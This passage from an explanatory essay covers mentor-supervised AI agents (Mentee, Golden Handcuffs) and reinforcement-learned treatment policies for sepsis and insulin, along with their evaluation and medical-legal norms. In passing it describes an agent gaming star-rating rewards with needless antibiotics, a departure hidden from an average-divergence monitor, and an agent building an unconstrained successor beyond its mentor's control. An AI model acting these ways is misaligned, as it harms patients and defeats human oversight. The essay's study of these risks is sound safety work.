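The number of questions grows so quickly because a space with many features contains vastly many situations that are far apart. A sepsis patient's record easily has dozens of features, so a doctor supervising this agent would make most of the decisions indefinitely. Plaut and colleagues assume the agent starts with no data, and expect that initial demonstrations could considerably reduce the number of questions.

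They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs an exact measure of distance, but detecting unfamiliar situations reliably remains an open problem. The mentor must also follow one fixed rule of a kind the agent can learn, which would exclude a rota of clinicians who treat sore throats differently.

This agent can match its mentor but can't improve on them. It learns only from the mentor's answers and never uses a reward, so it can't discover better actions.

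### Golden Handcuffs

An agent that also learns from rewards might do better than its mentor. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed one called Mentee, which maximises expected reward most of the time and explores by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. In a simple simulation where some mistakes were permanent, it outperformed both a weak mentor and the agents designed to try everything.

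But when Mentee isn't exploring, it does whatever it believes will earn the most reward, even if no mentor has ever done anything like it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) adds a restraint. Golden handcuffs are generous benefits that make an employee reluctant to leave. In this paper, the agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its initial beliefs allow for a reward as low as −*L*, where *L* is large. After a long period of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain from an untried scheme and much to lose.

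At each step the agent calculates the value of its best plan, on a scale where 1 means perfect reward from now on. Two conditions make it hand over control:

- If the value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
- At random, with a probability of t^(−1/3) at step *t*, a mentor takes over for a longer period, so that the agent can learn from what happens.

Otherwise the agent takes the action that it expects to earn the most. Suppose it sees a probability *p* that things have gone permanently wrong, with a reward of −L from now on. The value of its best plan is then at most

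$$(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot(-L)=1-(L+1)\,p$$

This reaches −1 when *p* is 2/(*L*+1), so with *L* = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is always enough to bring in a mentor. A larger *L* makes the agent more cautious.

### How well the handcuffed agent performs

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The number of exceptions in the first *T* steps grows slightly faster than T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million steps. The first condition, the safety trigger, has a finite expected number of uses, however long the agent runs.

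The proof uses a particular schedule of random handovers that would keep mentors busy. A handover that starts at step *t* lasts ln *t* / (6(1−γ)) steps, where γ sets how much weight the agent gives the future. If γ is 0.99, the agent mostly considers the next hundred steps or so. At the millionth step, it has a 1% chance of starting a handover, which would last about 230 steps, so mentors are in control roughly 70% of the time. At the billionth step, the figure is about 26%. It does approach zero, but it would take a long time before mentors were rarely needed.

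The bound on performance is also very loose. It limits the sum of the agent's squared shortfalls compared with the best mentor, and this sum can never exceed *T*. But one term of the bound is 6(L+1)²·T^(2/3). With L = 999, this term alone exceeds *T* until the agent has taken about 2 × 10^20 steps, so the bound is uninformative before then. Doubling *L* multiplies that number of steps by about 64. The agent might learn much faster than the bound implies, but Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested this, because their ideal agent considers every possible program as a model of its world. They hope that neural networks could approximate it.

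### No simple event before a mentor has caused it

The safety guarantee concerns events that a computer program can recognise from the record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards. An example is "the agent recommends this cough remedy to a patient on that new medicine". As in the last section, *K(E)* is the length in bits of the event's shortest description, and *C* is a fixed constant. If

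$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the reward-maximising part of the agent will never be the first to cause *E*. Only a mentor can do that.

Like the proof about ordinary imitators, this one uses altered copies, here of the agent's models of the world. The copies differ from the originals only in predicting a reward of −L forever once *E* has happened. If *E* has a short description, the copies start with enough weight to lower the value of any action that causes *E* to −1 or below, so the agent prefers something else. The agent's uncertainty about the world therefore restrains it, much as the pessimistic imitator's caution would, whereas an ordinary imitator's uncertainty about people gave the agent more freedom.

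In the clinic, an agent like this would not be the first to recommend the dangerous remedy, no matter how many five-star ratings it expected. If a simple new event occurs through an observation rather than an action, such as an alarm sounding for the first time, the agent immediately hands over to a mentor. The mentor only needs to know a safe action and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

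The required *L* grows very quickly, though. An event that takes 50 bits to describe, about six characters of text, needs an *L* of at least 10^15 even without the constant. Harms with long descriptions need a far larger *L*. If the mentors are themselves short programs, the guarantee can cover every action that no mentor would ever take. But people are not short programs, so the guarantee realistically covers only simple events when the mentors are human.

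### Bad precedents and safe mentors

The guarantee weakens each time an event happens. The reward-maximising part of the agent can cause *E* for the *n*th time only if

$$n\,(\log_2(n+1))^2>L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

If *L* is just large enough to stop the agent from causing *E* first, the guarantee no longer applies once a mentor has caused *E*. If *L* is a thousand times larger, the agent can't cause *E* until mentors have caused it 36 times.

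This makes sense when the event is harmless, because the agent needs to learn from what its mentors do. But suppose a tired clinician recommends the cough remedy to a patient on the new medicine, and the patient gives a five-star rating before the side effects begin. The agent now has evidence that the action earns a good reward and less reason to avoid it. One such mistake won't necessarily lead the agent to repeat it, but a few dozen could remove the protection entirely.

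Ebtekar and Cohen therefore need mentors who never cause the bad event. This is a strong requirement because a mentor takes over whatever situation the agent has created. A surgeon who operates safely might not be safe when taking over someone else's operation halfway through. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers must study how feasible this requirement is. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without its constraints that the mentor might be unable to stop.

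### Doing better than the mentor

An agent can learn the best policy from a mentor who is safe but often wrong. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy, whose agent can approach the best possible performance if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. According to Cohen, Catt and Hutter, that agent takes an action in a situation only if it has seen the mentor take the same action in that situation. It improves on the mentor by choosing more consistently among the mentor's actions. The method requires a finite number of situations, so that the agent can meet each of them again.

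The New York clinicians sometimes prescribed antibiotics for bronchitis and sometimes withheld them. If both choices counted as safe, an agent of this kind could learn to withhold them every time while making only choices the clinicians had made. But it would need a better reward than star ratings.

Golden Handcuffs can also do better than its mentors, since it maximises reward whenever it is in control. But it is only guaranteed to match the best of them, and its caution about new events extends to good ones. If no mentor can cure a disease, "the patient is cured" is a simple event that has never happened, and a sufficiently cautious agent won't be the first to cause it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can first prove they are safe.

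## What do we know when a learned treatment policy disagrees with doctors?

When an agent that learned from medical records recommends a treatment doctors rarely gave, the records usually can't show whether the agent is right, because they contain few patients who received that treatment. Researchers have studied this problem most in sepsis. Learned policies for sepsis look better than doctors in analyses of old records, but nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of whether following one saves lives. Computer-guided insulin dosing, by contrast, has been tested in small trials.

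### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids, and add vasopressors if fluids alone don't keep the patient's blood pressure up. Patients who need vasopressors have septic shock, and more than 40% of them die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors still debate the right balance between the two.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to learn that balance from records. Their agent, the AI Clinician, sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. It earned 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. The researchers trained it on patients from one Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. For safety, they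 let it choose only treatments that doctors had used reasonably often for patients in the same group.

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Its policy would have raised vasopressor use in the test hospitals from 17% of the time to 30%. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the policy's value at 84.5 points, against 56.9 for the doctors' policy. Mortality was also lowest among patients who received doses close to the recommended ones. Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the system had matched or beaten doctors' decisions 98% of the time. But no doctor had yet treated a patient on its advice, so the comparison was between estimates.

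In 2019 Russell Jeter and colleagues examined what the AI Clinician would have done for individual patients and objected that it sometimes recommended vasopressors for people with normal blood pressure. They also criticised its four-hour time steps, because a patient with sepsis can deteriorate much faster than that. Some of the patients may have had normal pressure only because they were already on the drugs, but a doctor would want to know that before raising the dose. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) gave further details of their work in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, partly because it brought together two very different communities, intensive care and machine learning.

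Learned policies can also disagree with each other. Komorowski and Celi helped develop an earlier sepsis policy, published in 2017, that recommended less vasopressor for severely ill patients than doctors gave.

Agreement can be misleading too. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) describes an agent that disagreed with doctors less about vasopressors than about fluids. This was partly because most patients never received vasopressors and the agent couldn't recommend them in any situation where no doctor had, which removed many of its opportunities to disagree.

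### Judging a policy that nobody has followed

The AI Clinician's 84.5 points came from *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how they would have done under another. The usual method in sepsis research is *weighted importance sampling*. It gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would have been likely to choose. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, write the weight of patient *i* and the estimated value of the policy as

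$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *s* is the patient's condition at step *t*, *a* is the treatment the patient received, π is the new policy, π_b is the doctors' policy and *G* is the patient's total reward.

Suppose a policy always picks a treatment that doctors choose 30% of the time. After one decision, 30% of the records still match the policy. After five, about 0.24% (0.3^5) do. Out of 10,000 patient records, about 24 would match, and the rest would get a weight of zero. The AI Clinician's records covered up to 72 hours each, or 18 decisions.

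| Decisions | Match if doctors choose the treatment 90% of the time | Match if doctors choose it 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.24% |
| 18 | 15% | 1 in 2.6 billion |

This is KL divergence in another form. Each decision in the right-hand column adds ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, so five decisions add about 6 nats. That is small by the standards of chatbot training.

The records that match may also have very unequal weights. Researchers therefore report an *effective sample size*, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Three records with weights of 1, 1 and 8 have an effective sample size of 100/66, or about 1.5, because the estimate depends mostly on one patient. With *n* records, the effective sample size is roughly *n*/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies over whole courses of treatment.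 Moving further from the reference policy therefore leaves less evidence for evaluating the new one, in addition to the risk of harm discussed in the last two sections.

Researchers can make the estimate more stable, but each method has a drawback. Komorowski and colleagues assumed that the AI Clinician's policy would choose its recommended treatment 99% of the time and another treatment the other 1%, so that no record had a weight of exactly zero. Sun and Tang mixed 10% of the doctors' policy into theirs and capped the largest weights. Both teams therefore evaluated a slightly different policy from the one they had trained. Other methods predict patients' outcomes with a model, but the model has to extrapolate to treatments that few patients received.

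The doctors' policy is itself an estimate. When Komorowski and colleagues estimated it 500 different ways, the lower confidence limit for the AI Clinician was above the upper limit for the doctors in only 66% of them.

None of these methods can correct for a factor that influenced the doctors but is missing from the records. If a doctor withheld fluid because a patient's legs were badly swollen, and nobody recorded the swelling, the patient looks identical in the records to others who could have tolerated the fluid.

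### Policies close enough to test

One response is to design policies that we can evaluate using the records. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, first model what doctors already do. They train decision trees, which group patients using a series of readable questions, such as which drug a patient took last and how active the disease is. Doctors tend to treat patients in the same group similarly. The simplest new policy gives every patient the most common treatment in their group.

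Always doing what most doctors do differs from ordinary imitation, which would also copy the doctors' variation. In the New York bronchitis visits, doctors gave an unjustified antibiotic about a quarter of the time, so a policy that always followed the majority would never prescribe one.

The researchers also tried policies that choose among the three most common treatments in the proportions doctors use them, and policies that pick whichever of the three had the best average outcome in the group. They compared these policies with reinforcement learning on two diseases. One dataset covered 1,565 people with rheumatoid arthritis, a long-term joint disease, whose doctors chose among eight kinds of treatment. The other covered 11,482 sepsis patients, with up to six decisions each. Higher scores are better for both diseases. The arthritis score is 10 minus an index of disease activity, and the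 sepsis score uses the same 100 points for survival or death as the AI Clinician.

| Policy | Arthritis score | Effective sample | Sepsis score | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best outcome among those three | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
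| Reinforcement learning, kept near doctors (BCQ) | −1.8 | 7 | 83.0 | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning, unconstrained (DQN) | 0.0 | 5 | 89.3 | 2 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1 | 97.9 | 2 |

Choosing treatment at random gets the highest sepsis score. Taken literally, its 97.9 points mean that 99% of patients would survive if doctors chose doses at random, compared with the 86% who actually survived. The estimate is so high because it depends on about two patients, who presumably survived. A researcher who looked only at the scores and left out the random policy could easily have announced that reinforcement learning had beaten the doctors.

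The majority policy has much better support, particularly in arthritis, where patients tend to stay on the same drug for a long time. Its estimated advantage there is a modest 1.8 points on an index from 0 to 76. In sepsis, the effective sample fell to 64 even for the most common treatment, roughly what would happen if doctors chose that treatment 55% of the time in each of six decisions. Allowing three treatments raised the sample tenfold, and the estimated gain of 3.5 points would mean survival of just under 88%.

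Matsson and colleagues argue that "what cannot be evaluated has limited practical value". That is a fair reason to try these policies first, but it doesn't make them better for patients. When most doctors are wrong, as many were about encainide in 1988, a policy that follows the majority extends the mistake to every patient. It also overrides doctors in the minority, who may have had good reasons that the records don't contain. The researchers acknowledge that such unrecorded reasons could bias their results, especially for policies that choose treatments by outcome.

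### OVISS

The largest recent study takes nearly the opposite approach. Its agent makes only one narrow decision, but makes it very differently from doctors. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study, examined patients in septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if blood pressure stays too low, but there is little trial evidence about when to start it.

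The study used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals in four datasets. The researchers trained the agent on 3,608 patients in California, kept 628 others from the same hospitals for testing, and then tested the resulting rule on 10,217 patients at 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. These are the results for the 227 hospitals, with medians for everything below the first row:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
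|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours from start of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose at that point (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ failure score (0 to 24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |
| Blood lactate (mmol/L, higher is worse) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule would therefore have given vasopressin to at least 5,698 people who never received it, and generally to people who were less ill than those the doctors chose.

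Kalimouttou and colleagues then checked, hour by hour, whether each patient's care matched the rule. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high when care matched (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients died when care did not match, that ratio would mean about 35% died when it did. The odds of needing a kidney machine were 0.47 times as high, and the odds of needing mechanical ventilation did not differ. The rule also did better overall in off-policy evaluation, though in the 628 Californian patients the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the rule or the doctors' care was better.

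Each hour, the agent could only decide whether to start vasopressin. It couldn't set the dose, stop the drug or change the fluids. But nothing limited how often it departed from the doctors. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal written for intensive care clinicians, points out that the training method let the agent choose, without penalty, an action that doctors had never taken in a given situation. Sun and Tang's agents, by contrast, could not choose treatments whose estimated probability under the doctors' policy was below a threshold.

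The rule was also sensitive to how the researchers defined success. The agent lost 20 points if the patient died, and gained 1 for each hour of survival and 1 to 3 for various improvements in the patient's condition. The Bottom Line calculates that, on the survival points alone, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44. The results were no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues gave the parts of the reward equal weights, or when they used two-hour steps.

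Other researchers are trying to derive the reward from doctors' judgements. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade each patient's course from 1 to 5 based on discharge summaries, then trained a reward to agree with the grades. The resulting policies were associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support, with about the same mortality as policies trained on survival alone. This reward captures differences between survivors that a count of deaths would miss. However, the evaluation again used past records, and the people who wrote the summaries worked alongside the doctors whose decisions the agent is supposed to improve on.

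### What matched care can show

In studies of both the AI Clinician and OVISS, patients did best when their doctors happened to do what the agent would have done. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* reports the same pattern for steroids in sepsis. Patients whose care matched the agent's choices may have been healthier or treated at better hospitals, so the pattern does not show that following the agent saves lives.

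A 1980 result from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial in heart attack survivors, is a famous warning about this. Among men assigned to a placebo, 15% of those who took most of their capsules died within five years, compared with 28% of those who took fewer. The capsules contained no drug, so the two groups must have differed in some other way.

Something similar could happen with vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early use may reflect closer monitoring, which could help patients whatever the drug does. Their data also omitted the source of each infection and when doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. They calculated that a hidden factor could explain the whole result only if it were associated with both matched care and death by a factor of about 1.46. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would make the result compatible with no effect, and prompt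 drainage could plausibly matter that much.

When the researchers adjusted for details of the hospital and intensive care unit in one group of 18 hospitals, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01, which is consistent with either a real benefit or none. They also checked whether matched care was associated with patients dying in an odd or an even hour, which it couldn't affect. It wasn't, but that kind of test would not show whether better hospitals explained the result.

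The kidney results are another reason for caution. The Bottom Line notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin showed no significant reduction in deaths and little improvement in kidney problems, whereas matched care in OVISS was associated with less than half the odds of needing a kidney machine. The trials may have mostly started the drug too late, or patients whose care matched the rule may have had healthier kidneys to begin with.

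There is also little evidence for the exact timing. Of 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and whose doctors started it, only 14% received it in the recommended hour. The Bottom Line adds that weighted importance sampling gives little weight to cases where the agent and the doctors differed. Those are probably the difficult cases, where advice would be most useful.

### What doctors do with advice they doubt

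*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examined difficult cases using a model that finds the 100 most similar situations in past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In 6,928 patients whom the model had not seen in training, its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors'. Among patients with abnormal results in at least five body systems, it scored 2.98 points lower. That deficit could be due to chance, but the model's advantage was significantly smaller in these patients than in the rest. The average over all patients, which is the figure studies usually report, did not show this weakness in the patients who most needed good advice.

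The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases each, based on real patients. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment without seeing the model's advice. The table shows how often the physicians chose a top-rated treatment, and how often they would have done so by always following the advice.

| Advice shown | Physicians' choices | Always following the advice |
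|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice significantly improved physicians' choices. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it, and significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluids with a different number of vasopressors, and these choices were much more likely to be top-rated than more distant ones. One physician wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

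Disagreement with a model may therefore be useful even when the model is wrong, because it makes the doctor think again. But it can also do harm. Physicians chose the exact treatment the model recommended 26.8% of the time when they saw its advice, compared with 8.0% without it, and they were not significantly better at resisting poor recommendations than good ones.

The study also measures quality by expert opinion. If the model had found a better treatment that the experts distrusted, the study would have counted following it as a mistake.

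### Zhao's evidence ladder

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) sorts the evidence for a learned policy into six rungs. Each rung depends on the ones below it but doesn't replace them.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem given to the agent make clinical sense? | Reasons for the choice of actions and rewards |
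| Identification | Can old records answer the question? | Checks for rare treatments, missing data and hidden causes |
| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? | Several kinds of off-policy evaluation |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Other rewards, hospitals and groups of patients |
| Prospective study | Does it help in real care? | Silent running alongside doctors, then controlled trials |
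| Lifecycle | Does it keep helping? | Monitoring, with a way to withdraw the policy |

OVISS got as far as stress testing, where it passed some tests but not others. Zhao argues that if small changes to the reward produce a very different policy, the researchers have "discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". He also argues that a policy should need more evidence the more quickly and irreversibly it can affect a patient. An autonomous prescriber would therefore need more evidence than a system that advises a doctor.

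Zhao describes a policy's distance from past practice as an indicator of "how much of the proposed intervention remains untested". One reason is that fewer records match a policy the further it departs from past practice. Another is that an unusual policy leaves more patients in conditions that are rare in the records. If hospitals followed the OVISS rule, intensive care units would soon have many patients on vasopressin and a low dose of norepinephrine, a combination that is fairly rare in the data. The agent's next decisions about these patients would rest on little experience, even if its first decisions were sound.

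This seems right as a warning about what a given set of records can support, but a policy that departs from practice may still have good evidence from other sources. If doctors neglect a treatment that large trials have shown to work, a policy that always gives it is far from practice but well tested. Giving the heart-rhythm drugs, by contrast, was close to practice but untested.

Zhao proposes that every study publish an *evidence card* reporting the policy's distance from past practice, the effective sample size, the share of decisions without reliable support in the data, the highest rung the policy has reached, and the policies the researchers rejected. If researchers filled it in honestly, readers would be less likely to mistake a score based on two patients for a clinical result.

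### Trials with patients

Few learned policies have reached the fifth rung. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 studies from 2014 to 2024 and found that research increased sharply after 2020, but Zhao describes the field as dominated by policies developed from old records. Randomised studies are more common for phone messages that encourage people to exercise or take their medicine, where a bad choice does little harm. Those studies often measure only how people respond soon after the message.

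Insulin has had the most attention of any drug in this area. The earlier test of anchored agents used simulated patients, but researchers have also tried insulin algorithms on real ones. Glucose responds within hours and is easy to measure, so even a small trial can be useful. In 2023, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reported a trial in 16 people of an agent that had learned by adjusting insulin for a model of a patient. The patients' average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had a severe episode of low glucose. The trial had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the agent and how much to closer attention.

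A larger trial, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), compared an AI-based adviser with senior physicians treating hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. It is unclear whether the adviser was trained by reinforcement learning. The trial included 149 adults at three centres and found the system noninferior, meaning that it was not worse than the physicians by more than a margin set in advance (Epocrates, *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes*, 2025). But the trial covered only five days of use, in patients whose diabetes was relatively well controlled (EMJ, *Is AI Safe and Effective in T2D Insulin Titration?*).

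The newest trial lasted longer but did not compare the algorithm with doctors. University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) reports that 30 people adjusted their insulin for 16 weeks, either by following weekly advice from an algorithm linked to a continuous glucose monitor or by checking their own blood sugar. Time in a safe glucose range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% with the algorithm and from 50.2% to 55.3% without it, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Algorithm That Recommends Insulin Dose Adjustments Shows Promise* (2026). Some of this large difference may come from the monitor, and the algorithm may not be a reinforcement learner.

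Other insulin policies have so far been tested less directly. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes an agent called GLUCOSE, trained on the records of 5,228 patients. Its estimated reward was higher than the clinicians' in the original data and at a second site, where it was −0.63 against their −1.02. In later comparisons it performed about as well as senior clinicians or better. All of these comparisons used recommendations and estimates, and none was a trial in which patients received the doses GLUCOSE chose.

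A sepsis trial would have to be much bigger than any of these because its main outcome would be death. Researchers would need about 2,900 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%. They would also have to decide whether to test the policy on its own or as advice to doctors. If doctors could overrule the agent, as they surely could at first, the trial would measure how well they do with its advice, and the policy itself could remain partly untested in the cases where doctors disagreed with it most.

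## Which medical norms carry over to AI agents?

Medical norms that require good reasons and good evidence for a treatment carry over to AI agents fairly well, because a court or committee can apply them no matter who proposed the treatment. Rules that depend on a clinician's intentions carry over poorly, as does the assumption that an innovator can treat only a few patients before other people notice.

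### Purpose and size

Under the Belmont rule, the purpose of a departure from standard practice determines whether an ethics committee must review it. A KL anchor, which limits how far an AI agent's behavior moves from a reference policy, measures only the size of the departure, and people can get round both tests.

Lewis, who consults for institutions on ethics committees, calls "innovative care" an intentional loophole in the American regulations. He imagines a clinician who tests a theory on patients, calls it innovative treatment, and gets a hospital administrator to agree, on very little information, that it isn't research. When Lewis asked the federal office for human research protections about such treatments, it replied that an activity that doesn't meet the definition of research is not research, though other regulators might have authority over it.

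Clinicians can also try a new procedure first and seek approval for research later. In Relias Media's *IRBs Can Learn to Deal With Medical Innovation Ambiguity*, the ethicist Stephanie Solomon Cargill describes doctors who performed fairly risky, non-standard procedures as innovation, then asked her university's ethics committee for permission to study the records. Such applications get little scrutiny because reading old records harms almost nobody. Her working group has discussed letting doctors publish these results without prior review only if they have fewer than five cases. An AI company could do the same by describing an agent's new treatment as patient care and publishing the outcomes afterwards.

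The size test misses different problems. An agent that prescribes needless antibiotics to raise its star rating would pass, because it stays close to what clinicians do. An agent can also concentrate a large departure on a few people. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a rare blood disease, and the agent always gives these patients a treatment that clinicians choose for them 1% of the time. The divergence is 4.6 nats for each of them, but if the agent treats everybody else as clinicians would, the average is only 0.0046 nats, which a developer monitoring the average would hardly notice.

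Using both tests would catch more than using either alone, though neither measures risk. A hospital that measured how far its doctors depart from usual practice would notice a doctor who had given a nerve drug to two hundred coughing patients, even if the doctor meant well.

Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, sort clinical AI by risk, considering the scientific case for a system, the ways it could fail in a particular hospital, and its likely harms and benefits. Minimal-risk systems count as standard use and need little more than monitoring. Moderate-risk systems are "innovative" and high-risk ones "experimental", and both need closer supervision, stronger evidence and research ethics approval. This approach is closer to Robert Levine's 1975 position that review boards should examine innovative therapy than to the rule the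 Belmont Report adopted.

The main example for the risk-rating scheme is a chatbot that explains operations to patients and seeks their consent, a job that stays much the same from one patient to the next. The scheme is less suited to an agent that chooses treatments, because it classifies the whole system. A hospital could reasonably rate a bronchitis agent as low-risk when it is introduced, but that rating wouldn't help anyone spot an unusual recommendation the agent made later.

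### A sound minority

British negligence law doesn't require most doctors to agree with a treatment decision. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered the death of a 39-year-old man whose cardiologist had not offered him anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. Some doctors would have prescribed them, but others agreed with the cardiologist because the man was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis. The court found that she had not been negligent.

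The judges explained the law with an example in which ten treatments are possible and a doctor considers four of them reasonable. The doctor needn't mention the other six if a responsible body of doctors would support ruling them out. But the doctor must tell the patient about all four reasonable treatments, with their risks and advantages, not only the one the doctor recommends.

The four have the same legal standing even if nearly every doctor chooses the first. The body of doctors who support a treatment can also be tiny. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), English judges accepted the practice of about eleven spinal specialists among more than a thousand surgeons. A reference policy trained on all those surgeons would assign such a practice a probability of around 1%.

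Imagine a condition for which most clinicians give the usual treatment, a quarter follow a careless habit, and a few specialists do something unusual but well reasoned.

| Practice | Share of clinicians | Could a court accept it? | Divergence if the agent always follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 74% | Yes | 0.3 nats |
| Careless habit | 25% | Probably not | 1.4 nats |
| Sound minority practice | 1% | Yes | 4.6 nats |

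The agent's penalty for adopting the specialists' practice is more than three times its penalty for adopting the careless habit. A KL anchor therefore tends to eliminate sound minority practices unless the reward for them is large, and it partly protects bad habits.

Developers could get closer to the legal test by asking a panel of doctors which treatments are reasonable and giving each of those the same probability in the reference policy. In the court's example, always choosing the same one of the four reasonable treatments would then have a divergence of ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, and the six rejected treatments would be ruled out. That seems better than setting probabilities by how many doctors favor each treatment, but the panel would have to judge treatments for every kind of patient, and the method would exclude any good treatment that no doctor yet supports.

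American law is also moving away from custom. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a group of judges and lawyers whose summaries of the law influence courts, finished a restatement of malpractice law. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, customary practice informs the new standard but doesn't determine it. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) explains that juries can sometimes override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards, though many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. Where courts adopt the restatement, a hospital can use the fact that its agent does what most doctors do as evidence, but not as a complete defence.

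### Who answers, and who consents?

A doctor who departs from standard practice can lose a lawsuit or a licence. An AI agent has no money or career to lose, so someone else has to answer for what it does, and everyone involved has a reason to deny responsibility. The developer didn't choose the patients, the hospital can't see why the model recommended what it did, and the clinician deferred to the model after hearing that it outperformed clinicians.

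One proposal is to model the oversight of AI agents that keep learning on the way senior doctors supervise trainees. Mitchell (2024), in *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine*, summarises the case for this made by Anthony Weiss, the chief medical officer of a Boston hospital. Weiss argues that regulators approve a device once, but a system that keeps learning turns into a different device.

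In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed licensing medical AI systems. Bergman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that a system would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate in the American medical licensing exams. It would then work under supervision in the clinic that wanted to use it, with clinicians reviewing its cases. The licence would cover a limited range of tasks, perhaps taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone, and would expire after a year or two. The institution that deployed the system would have to test it on its own patients, track outcomes and report harm.

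This at least makes someone responsible for a bad departure. But licensing exams mostly test knowledge of accepted practice, so a high score is poor evidence that an agent's departures are sound. The comparison with trainees also stops holding once supervision ends. Bergman wants some agents to work with little or no supervision eventually, because he thinks nothing else can make up for the shortage of doctors. A newly qualified doctor who works alone becomes personally responsible, but responsibility for an agent working alone stays with the institution, which may know less about the individual patient than a supervising doctor would.

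Consent is difficult for a different reason. A surgeon can explain what is unusual about an operation, but a clinician who passes on an agent's advice may not know that the advice is unusual. Software could do better than people here, because the reference policy estimates how often clinicians would do the same. A hospital could have the agent report that "clinicians start this drug at this point in about 5% of similar patients" and name the usual alternative. Few surgeons could give such a figure. However, the figure would be least reliable for unusual patients, and it would not help someone who is unconscious with septic shock.

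Agreeing to a treatment is different from agreeing to be experimented on. *The Belmont Report* suggests that a research participant may want to know considerably more than an ordinary patient, since the procedure may be neither necessary for their care nor fully understood. If an agent chooses a treatment partly to learn from it, the patient would have to know that too.

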